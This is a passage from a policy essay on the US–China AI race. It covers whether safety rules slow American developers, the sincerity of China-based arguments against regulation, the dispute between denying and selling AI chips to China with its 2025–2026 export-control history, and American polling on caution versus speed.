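Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports scores from a site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Conaway, in *Τι θα συμβεί αν η Κίνα κερδίσει την κούρσα της ΤΝ*, reports that the next edition put the lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, even though private investment in American AI was more than 23 times China's. The lead had therefore changed little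 after a year in which Washington had removed rules in order to pull ahead. However, these scores reflect what people like in a chatbot, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in their ability to do research or hack.

Abiri infers from the narrow lead that something so easily lost isn't worth much sacrifice, but an opponent could infer that a country only a few months ahead can't risk a three-month review. Who is right depends on whether being first for a few months would be decisive. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly think it might be. Everyone else should find a delay of some weeks tolerable.

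Abiri has plenty of evidence that rules need not slow an industry, but most of it comes from outside AI. British financial regulators let firms try out new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorization by 40 percent. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. IBM says that common standards for documenting data cut the time it spent clearing outside data by 58 percent, though IBM also sells tools for AI governance. None of these firms was training a frontier model. Companies in the British program also attracted more investment than those outside it, but they were probably more promising to begin with, which may help explain the difference.

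His example from medicine can also support the other side. After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge fees and set deadlines, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9, which shows that a regulator with money and clear procedures can work much faster. But a 9.9-month review would still use up between 40 and 80 percent of the one- to two-year lead that Alexander assumes.

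The best argument that rules slow a country down relies on requirements unlike those in the bills Alexander examined, such as compulsory approval before release. Contrary to the common claim that Chinese companies face no rules, China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months for approval, but regulators got faster with experience and later cleared most leading models within weeks. A new American agency might be equally slow in its first year, and a six-month delay matters in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

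Rules for the users of AI may hurt a country's competitiveness more than rules for its developers. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of Colorado's 2024 law, under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in important decisions must assess it for discrimination every year, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. A company with billions of dollars can hire lawyers to comply, but a small clinic may decide not to use AI. Alexander thinks this is where China hopes to win, by putting slightly worse models to work in factories and public services while Americans hesitate. Banking offers a precedent. Abiri cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

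Fifty state laws would multiply such costs, so the companies that asked Congress for a single national standard had a reasonable point. But their argument supports replacing state laws with a federal one, and the ten-year ban would have blocked state laws without adding any federal safety rules.

Companies also warn that talent and investment will leave for countries with fewer rules, but the evidence for this is thin. In one survey, 43 percent of British technology founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the organization behind it pointed to shortages of capital and skilled staff. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, on whom Abiri relies, likewise blames Europe's weak technology sector mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, and restrictions on immigration and hiring, but she accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for small firms.

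Safety rules can also protect the American lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to say how they keep unreleased model weights from being stolen or altered. If China gains more from American secrets than from its own discoveries, preventing one serious theft could easily outweigh the days of delay such a rule caused. Alexander therefore thinks it is too early to say whether such laws would lengthen or shorten the lead. He adds that a small accident could cause a panic, and that any rules Congress passed then would be much stricter.

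Abiri makes a broader version of this point. He argues that without checks on models and on orders for synthetic DNA, a country racing ahead would help small groups make biological weapons, and its rival would have the same capabilities months later anyway. He is right that a lead offers no protection against a terrorist using an American model. But American rules wouldn't stop the terrorist from using a foreign model with weaker safeguards, so the benefit of regulating alone also shrinks as other countries catch up.

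Disclosure, security and testing requirements for the largest developers thus appear to set the United States back by days or weeks, and might save it more time than that. Compulsory approval could cause months of delay if the government ran it badly. Broad duties on everyone who uses AI could do harm that nobody has measured well. People who say that "regulation" will make the United States lose the race to China seldom distinguish between these kinds of rules, and the bills they have fought hardest, such as SB 1047, were aimed at the developers best able to bear the cost of complying.

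### Telling a sincere belief from a convenient one

Someone who opposes a rule because of China should change their mind, at least a little, when the facts about China change, but some opponents of regulation seem not to. In January 2025, David Sacks cited DeepSeek's success, a sign that the American lead was small, as a reason to have fewer rules. In May 2026, Trump cited the size of the American lead for the same purpose. Gupta warned senators against rules on the grounds that China had them, while Sacks said that China would never hamper its own companies as Biden had hampered American ones. Each of these claims can be defended separately. But if opposite claims about the American lead and about China's strictness are all used to argue against regulation, the speakers' opposition probably doesn't depend on China.

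A second check is whether people also apply the argument about China to policies they like. Alexander complains that some of those who call safety rules a gift to China also want to sell it advanced chips, which he thinks would shrink the American lead far more. His point is suggestive, but it depends on his own idea of what winning means. Sacks thinks the United States wins when the world runs on American technology, and on that view selling chips is consistent with cutting rules.

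It is also hard to tell why people change their positions. In May 2023, at the first of the hearings that Leach studied, Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." By then OpenAI had much more to lose from a licensing agency, and the White House had become hostile to the idea. DeepSeek had also shown that Chinese developers were closer to American ones than many Americans thought. This could have sincerely changed Altman's mind, or he could have used it as an excuse.

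The September calls for a slowdown are better evidence of sincerity than any of this, since the executives risked annoying the president and were asking for something that could delay their own products. The calls show that the executives were sincerely concerned about AI, but not whether they had believed what their companies said about China a year earlier. Perhaps they had, and had since come to think that losing control of AI was the greater danger.

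Whether officials sincerely believe in the race with China matters less than where they got the belief. People who hear a sales pitch often enough can come to believe it. Transformer reports that many of the most influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley now treat the race as a simple fact. A senator who votes against a safety bill out of real fear of China may have learned that fear from a company with a stake in the vote.

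Legislators could ask opponents of a rule how many days of delay they think it would cause, how far ahead of China they think the United States is, and what they would accept instead, rather than guess at their motives. Those who sincerely fear losing to China should object much less to a rule that causes a week's delay than to one that causes a year's, and should welcome rules that make American models harder to steal.

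## How the same appeal supports opposite policies on chips and compute

Chip controls can slow Chinese AI developers, just as safety rules can slow American ones. People who all say they want the United States to win disagree about whether to use these controls.

### Why governments focus on chips

Chips are easier to control than models or ideas, both of which leak, because few companies can make the best chips. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang should put the nation first*, Nvidia has more than 90 percent of the global market for graphics processors (GPUs) in AI data centers. GPUs are the main type of AI chip. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A government that can influence these three companies can influence most of the world's supply.

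Officials can also count and rate chips, so they can set numerical limits on them, which they could not do for ideas. American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which combines its calculation speed with the length of the numbers it handles. A regulation that took effect in November 2026 limits the compute that a data center may provide to Chinese companies without a license to 12 million points. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

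Control over chips is still far from complete. Traders can smuggle them, and a company that can't import chips can rent them over the internet from a data center in another country.

### Denial policy and diffusion policy

Denial policy means keeping a rival's AI behind by restricting its access to advanced chips. The reasoning is:

1. AI that could give one country a decisive strategic advantage may be only a few years away.
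2. Building and running it takes enormous amounts of compute.
3. China can't make enough good chips for itself in that time.
4. Every advanced chip that China goes without therefore delays its AI or limits how widely it can use it.

One appeal to national interest holds that the United States should refuse to sell China advanced chips and keep it from getting the machines to make them. The Biden administration adopted this policy in its October 2022 export controls. Anthropic supports it, and keeping chips from adversaries is part of Amodei's entente strategy.

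Diffusion policy means seeking national advantage by selling one's own chips and models as widely as possible. Its advocates reason differently:

1. The contest with China is a long commercial one, and the winner will be the country whose technology the rest of the world uses.
2. China can already make enough chips for its most important projects, so refusing to sell to it mostly helps Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips.
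3. Developers who have written their software for one kind of chip rarely switch to another.
4. Sales abroad strengthen the American chip industry.

So the United States should sell to almost everyone, including China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that the aim was a world whose AI infrastructure runs on American technology (Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*). David Sacks made a similar case inside the White House until March 2026, when he gave up the title of AI czar to co-chair an advisory council. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," he said in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

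Huang also argues that the national interest is broader than the interests of companies that build models. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described AI as a "five-layer cake" that runs from energy and chips up to models and applications. He asked why one layer should lose an entire market so that another could benefit. The question serves his interests as a chip seller, but it is fair because the United States has an interest in all five layers.

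Both sides would sell China some chips and withhold others. Huang agrees that America should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. Trump, who has allowed some sales, has repeatedly supported keeping Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, out of China. An appeal to the national interest doesn't determine how much to restrict. In 2022, Eric Schmidt asked whether the United States should cut 15 percent or 85 percent of its technological ties with China, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

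### Chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia responded to the 2022 controls by designing weaker chips that complied. One was the H20, which is far from Nvidia's best but runs trained models well. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Huang had lobbied Trump personally, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had to do without them.

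Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack." According to Phenomenal World, the remark, which recalled the opium trade, angered Chinese officials. They told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of any Nvidia chip. By October, Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero (Fortune (2025)).

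In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers a much better chip, the H200, if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's most advanced products. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that the conditions set in January required a third party to test the chips in the United States and Nvidia to certify that American buyers had enough. They also limited China to half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States and barred the Chinese military from using them.

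Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 show that Chinese buyers sought 3.4 million Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips between December and May, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000. It approved 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

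Hardly any of these chips reached China. None had shipped by May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In July, Kessler told Congress that very few had been delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Chinese officials seem to have been partly responsible. In January they reportedly told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026).

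Smugglers have also supplied Chinese buyers. Phenomenal World puts the black market in GPUs at $1 billion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

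The senators were most interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer that faces allegations of helping provide restricted chips to China. American intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with whom Jensen Huang has admitted an affair, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing calls the claim unfounded. Jensen Huang says he didn't believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. He resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the day he returned.

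### The rules in force and the bills in Congress

The Commerce Department can still license H200s for China case by case, but the rules on rented compute changed on November 19, 2026. The department had previously advised that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with computing power above the 12-million-point limit. Data centers already doing so have 90 days to get a license. By May, the department had approved over a thousand times as many chips for delivery to China itself as the limit allows.

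Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. The new regulation repealed most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide system of restrictions that the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 it would not enforce (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

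The regulation had almost immediate effects. The Chinese AI company Moonshot canceled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and TSMC reportedly halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licenses.

Congress is likely to go further. Three bills are not yet law, but on December 3 congressional leaders finalized an agreement to attach them to the annual defense act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

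- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after they leave the country.
- The Match Act would apply American controls to foreign makers of chipmaking tools, after a period of negotiation with their governments. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

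One argument for writing the controls into law is that a president can trade them away if they exist only as regulations. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that a law would let Trump tell Xi Jinping that he had no power to loosen the controls. A law would make denial policy more durable, but it would also take away something the United States could offer in negotiations.

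### What the evidence suggests about the two policies

The case for denying China chips has come to depend less on when AGI will arrive, which nobody knows. Patel built his argument on the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic, an American company, reached that capability first and gave other American companies time to fix their software before releasing the model more widely. Patel argued that if a Chinese developer had got there first, Americans would have had no such warning. He added that a million AI hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand, and that running a million takes more chips.

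Huang answered that the argument would work only if China had no compute, and that China already has enough to train such a model. Patel replied that there is no threshold and any extra compute helps. Both could be right, because if China concentrates its chips on one project, controls may not stop it from training a dangerous model but would still limit how many copies it could run. When Huang said that the importance of the next few years might be a reason to get every model onto American chips, Patel asked how that would prevent an attack. "There's no guarantee either way," Huang said. That was a weak reply, because a model can hack just as well on an American chip as on a Chinese one. People who expect the next few years to be decisive should therefore favor denying China chips.

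The second disagreement is about whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Huang points out that Huawei has had a record year and that several Chinese chip companies have gone public. He says Huawei shipped "millions" of chips, without giving an exact number. Patel cites estimates that China can produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, because its manufacturers lack the most advanced lithography machines. According to Patel, Huawei's 910C chip has a third to a half of the H200's performance.

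The controls probably helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. But China was trying to become self-sufficient before 2022, and its officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale. Relaxing the controls did not restore Nvidia's market. The effect also depends on what the United States restricts. A ban on chips gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines makes it harder for them to supply those customers.

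Huang's own account casts doubt on the assumption that Chinese chips would replace American ones. He told Patel that China has empty data centers with power already connected. If so, Chinese companies could install Nvidia's chips in addition to Huawei's. By Patel's comparison, the 879,000 approved chips would have provided as much computing power as 1.8 to 2.6 million of the 910C. If Huawei's "millions" means two or three million similar chips, the approved sales would have added about as much compute as Huawei's output for the whole year.

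Chinese developers also behave as though they are short of chips. Patel says that leaders at DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, have called compute their bottleneck, and Chinese buyers requested almost four times as many chips as the Commerce Department approved. Phenomenal World treats DeepSeek's success in January 2025 as proof that controls fail, because the company either didn't need American chips or got them illegally. But it is also possible that DeepSeek did well with limited compute and would have done better with more.

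The third disagreement is about whether selling chips makes buyers dependent on them. Huang said that chips are not like cars, because moving software to a different chip takes a lot of time and money. Patel replied that Apple and Tesla sold excellent products in China for years without preventing Chinese competitors from catching up, and that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Companies as large as Anthropic can afford to switch, but a small developer in Kenya or Indonesia is more likely to use whatever works immediately. Huang's argument therefore applies better to the rest of the world than to China, whose government can order companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips whatever it costs them.

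Dependence on American chips gives the United States power over a buyer only if it might cut off the supply. Each cutoff, like that of the H20, gives other buyers a reason to look for other suppliers, so a government that wants the world to rely on its chips can use this power only rarely.

All this favors keeping the most advanced chips from China and selling them widely elsewhere, which is close to American policy in late 2026. When the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls announced the November regulation, it promised to promote American technology around the world and to keep it from those who might threaten national security (BIS, 2026). But the two aims conflict in places like Malaysia, where a data center that buys American chips may rent them to a Chinese company.

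### Accusations of disloyalty

Each side of this debate has accused the other of failing its country. On a podcast in 2025, Huang called the label "China hawk" "a badge of shame" and said that China hawks were not patriotic. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner replied that Huang's own first duties were to the nation and the Constitution. (Its writer disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares.) *Jensen Huang crosses a line*, published in Domino Theory, called his comments "tantamount to carrying water for the Chinese Communist Party."

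In January 2026, Nvidia said that critics of the H200 decision were unintentionally promoting the interests of blacklisted foreign competitors. That month Sacks endorsed a social media post that opposed the AI Overwatch Act and alleged that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the bill, and the committee approved it 42 to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

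By December most of the accusations were against Nvidia. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, opened the hearing by saying that "allegiance to this country is not negotiable," and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren spoke of Huang and his friends in the administration making money "from selling out" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang began his statement by calling himself "a proud American." He admitted that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

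Congress can properly ask whether Nvidia ignored signs of smuggling. The answer would show how far officials can rely on the company to police its own sales, but not whether licensed sales to China help or harm the United States. Evidence of smuggling doesn't clearly favor either policy, because supporters of export controls can cite it as a reason to enforce them better, and opponents can cite it as a sign that they don't work.

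Nvidia's response to the GAIN AI Act is better evidence of its motives. The act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of that year's defense bill, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them. Nvidia said that the act rested on "doomer science fiction" and addressed a problem that didn't exist. Sacks urged senators to drop it, and negotiators removed it from the final law. Yet in December 2026, Huang told the Senate that the best chips should go to American companies first. The act's sponsor, Jim Banks, reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against such a requirement. Huang said he didn't know the details of the act.

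The bill required more than Huang's principle does. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, exporters would also have had to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market. A company could reasonably object to that and still believe in serving Americans first. But Nvidia also said that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything, and if that was true, promising to serve them first would have been a very small burden.

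The administration has also been inconsistent. In the week of the H200 announcement, Sacks defended a plan to override state AI laws by arguing that those laws would let China "race ahead." *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, a column by Dave Lee (2025), concluded that China is a useful bogeyman until technology companies want to sell there. A believer in diffusion policy could consistently support both overriding state laws and selling H200s to China. It is harder to explain why the same official would fear losing a few months to state laws but not to the compute in hundreds of thousands of H200s.

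### Data centers and power plants as national projects

The two camps agree that the United States should build more compute at home. On the day Huang testified, Trump signed a law to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, and presented it as a way to compete with China. He said that China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years while the United States had built one (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

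The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) describes the law's main terms. Agencies will generally have two years to finish an environmental impact statement and 90 days to issue the remaining permits. Opponents will have 150 days to bring many kinds of lawsuit. New data centers must have a plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or supply their own. Environmental groups and some leading House Democrats opposed the law because they thought it weakened environmental review, tribal consultation and court oversight.

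The comparison with China is more relevant here than in most debates about regulation. Huang told Patel that a shortage of energy limits American computing, whereas China has so much power that it can make up for worse chips by using more of them. If he is right, a transmission line could do more for the American lead than another year of chip controls. But the law also covers gas pipelines and mines, many of which have nothing to do with AI. Its supporters promoted it as a source of jobs and lower bills too, and Trump didn't mention data centers in his remarks. Competition with China was one of several reasons 46 House Democrats and most Republicans backed the law, and it is impossible to tell how many votes it changed.

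### Sovereign compute in other countries

Governments outside the United States and China also appeal to the national interest. They want "sovereign" compute, meaning data centers on their own territory and under their own laws that a foreign government or company can't switch off. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories," each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Phenomenal World describes European warnings that the continent could become a "digital colony" and similar hopes of independence in Brazil and Kenya.

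These projects rarely provide as much independence as the word "sovereign" suggests. A government can own the building, the electricity supply and the data, but it usually has to buy the chips from Nvidia, and the United States can decide whether to license the sale. In November, Washington added Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia to the list of countries that need licenses. Because American buyers are exempt, a Brazilian company may now have to wait for permission to install chips in São Paulo, while an American competitor there does not.

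The AI Action Plan offers American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance." Many governments will accept, because the alternatives are Chinese chips or very little compute. But the argument for diffusion assumes that customers rarely switch suppliers (premise 3), and this worries governments concerned about sovereignty. The more convincingly American officials make that argument to Congress, the more reason they give Brazil or France to keep a second supplier.

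## What experiments and polls show about the public

Politicians and companies that cite competition with China presumably expect the argument to persuade voters. Few researchers have tested whether it does, but pollsters have often asked Americans how much they care about leading in AI and what they would give up for it. Most Americans want the United States to lead, and most also want safety rules that might slow American developers.

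### The 2018 experiment

In June 2018, the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe divided the respondents at random into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read one of these messages:

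- a nationalist message, which described military and technology leaders who wanted much more government investment in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project;
- a warning about war, which described how the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk's view that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war;
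- a common-humanity message, which repeated the warning but replaced Musk's words with the physicist Stephen Hawking's, including his hope that researchers could "create AI for the good of the world."

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China on the dangers, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

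The nationalist message did not increase support for military investment. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), people who read no message averaged 0.62 and those who read the nationalist one averaged 0.54. The standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so a gap this small could easily be chance. The war warning lowered the average to 0.43, a drop of more than twice the standard error. (These averages follow from the answers that the Center for the Governance of AI published for each group, leaving out the 13 percent or so who said they didn't know.)

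The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, reports that a message warning of war reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. This figure seems to be the fall in the average score relative to the group that read no message, and it makes the effect sound larger than it was. The share of people who agreed with investing more fell from 49 to 46 percent, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent.

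Even this effect is uncertain. The common-humanity message contained the same warning, but people who read it averaged 0.61, almost exactly the same as those who read no message. Perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning, or Musk's mention of a world war caused most of the effect. The result could also be luck, because Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two questions. Even if no message had any effect, at least one of the six comparisons would look this strong roughly one time in ten. None of the messages clearly changed support for cooperating with China.

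The nationalist message may have failed because every participant had already read about an arms race. The experiment so measured only what a call to stay ahead of China adds to the race narrative, not the effect of the narrative itself. It also took place more than four years before ChatGPT and the broad American controls on chips. Nobody appears to have repeated it, so it is weak evidence of how Americans would respond to the same messages now.

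On average, people mildly supported both investment and cooperation, and they did not treat the two as alternatives. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one perfectly predicted opposition to the other, and 0 would mean no relation. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.12 among those who read the war warning. The warning may have led a few people to see a conflict between the two policies, but most did not.

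### How much Americans want to lead

RAND asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 how important it was that the United States be the world leader in AI "development and use." According to *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 percent answered 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "critical to U.S. national interest," and 72 percent answered 6 or higher. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China led. RAND funded the survey with its own income and philanthropic gifts.

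Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults conducted a year later, in June 2026, is consistent with no change in opinion, although its results look less enthusiastic. Only 43 percent called American leadership in developing AI extremely or very important. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, bringing the total to 77 percent, and many in that second group might have chosen a 6 or 7 on RAND's scale. Pew also asked how important leadership was "if at all," which may have made it easier to answer that it wasn't. A politician could use the two surveys to claim either that three-quarters of Americans want to lead or that fewer than half care much about it.

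Views differ widely by party and age. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican thought leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The figure was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over, but 26 percent among those under 30. A larger share of the under-30 group, 36 percent, said leading was not too important or not important at all.

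RAND also found that people who were more familiar with AI applications rated American leadership as more important, after controlling for sex, education and age. They were not noticeably more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that many people want the United States to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while worry about China comes from broader views of that country. This is plausible, but the survey can't show that learning about AI makes people want the United States to lead. People who like new technology may be more likely both to use AI and to want their country to be good at it.

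Many Americans also think their country has fallen behind. In Pew's survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent said the United States was, while 18 percent thought they were about equal and a third weren't sure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of those countries, a clear majority believed China was ahead. The best American models still lead, so respondents who were judging by the most capable models were wrong, but some may have been thinking of robots or factories.

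People who believe China is ahead might be expected to want fewer rules so that their own country can catch up. Most Americans don't.

### Choosing between caution and speed

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between careful and rapid AI development, and most of the organizations behind these polls had a stake in the debate.

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a poll by Public First, a London consultancy. In the foreword, the director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged policymakers to build public support for policies that would keep the United States on course in the AI race. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path," according to TIME, ran a poll the following month. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on similar questions two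 years later. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).

| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues, May 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if a country like China takes the lead | Stay at the frontier and have the world's most powerful systems | 35% | 43% |
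| AI Policy Institute in TIME, June 2024 | Use the American advantage to stop every country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
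| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Require safeguards against bioweapons and loss of control | Have no regulation and hold users responsible for illegal acts | 78% | 8% |

Support for caution ranges from 35 to 80 percent across the polls. It is lowest in Public First's poll, where anyone who chose caution had to accept that China might take the lead. The AI Policy Institute's poll a month later also mentioned China, but its cautious option was to use America's advantage to restrain everyone, so choosing it did not mean letting China take the lead.

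In another question from the same poll, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The pollsters had described the careful approach as a way to prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. This wording made caution seem patriotic as well as safe, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would choose if safety and national advantage conflicted.

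Support for an AI policy depends on the alternative a poll offers. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll described a local ban on data centers in identical words but paired it with two different alternatives. When the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. Support fell to 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with safety requirements and other guardrails. Similarly, the 78 percent who wanted required safeguards were choosing them over no regulation at all, which is an easy position to reject. On a question closer to the dispute in Washington, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. Across eight versions of the question about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Some of the questions mentioned slower innovation as a drawback, but none of the published results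 measured what voters would choose if the drawback were a Chinese lead.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result, and more Republicans favored such rules than opposed them. In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, most wanted AI rules even if the rules would make American companies less competitive globally.

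These results seem to contradict Public First's. Americans may have become more cautious between 2024 and 2026 as AI became more capable and more familiar. But Public First asked about "letting" China take the lead, which sounds like giving up, while Change Research described the loss only as a possibility. Pollsters would have to repeat one of the questions in the same words to measure how far opinion has moved.

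In 2023, the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov, an established polling company, to repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. So if the institute's polls overstate support for caution, the reason is more likely to be the wording of the questions than the people who answered. The Gallup result is more persuasive because its sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had less reason to want it. The project exists to strengthen America's position against its rivals, yet the survey found 80 percent in favor of keeping safety rules.

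*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll whose sponsor had a more obvious interest in the results. The sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. The poll found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America's technological lead over China is important. But people can agree with all of these, so the poll doesn't show which one they would give up if they had to choose.

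### How people can want both a lead and strict rules

In the Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed. At least 59 percent must therefore have given both answers.

RAND's respondents gave a similar pair of answers. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 48 percent rated monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI as 10 out of 10 in importance, and 78 percent rated it at least 6. Both figures are higher than those for American leadership in the same survey. RAND had published the leadership results first and concluded from them that the public appeared to think winning the race "should be a top national priority." A high score for leadership can't establish that, because respondents could give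 a conflicting goal an equally high score.

People who want both safety and a national lead in AI may value both but put safety first when they have to choose. They may also doubt that they have to choose, since some safety rules cause little delay and others protect the lead. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, most voters wanted stricter security at AI companies and worried that China would steal the companies' models, and 63 percent thought exporting powerful models to potential adversaries should be illegal.

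Others may want their country to win but expect to gain little from it themselves. Dupont and colleagues found that only 7 percent of Americans thought AI was likely to raise workers' wages. Strict rules seem worthwhile to a voter who expects companies to receive most of the benefits of a lead but thinks everyone would suffer from an accident.

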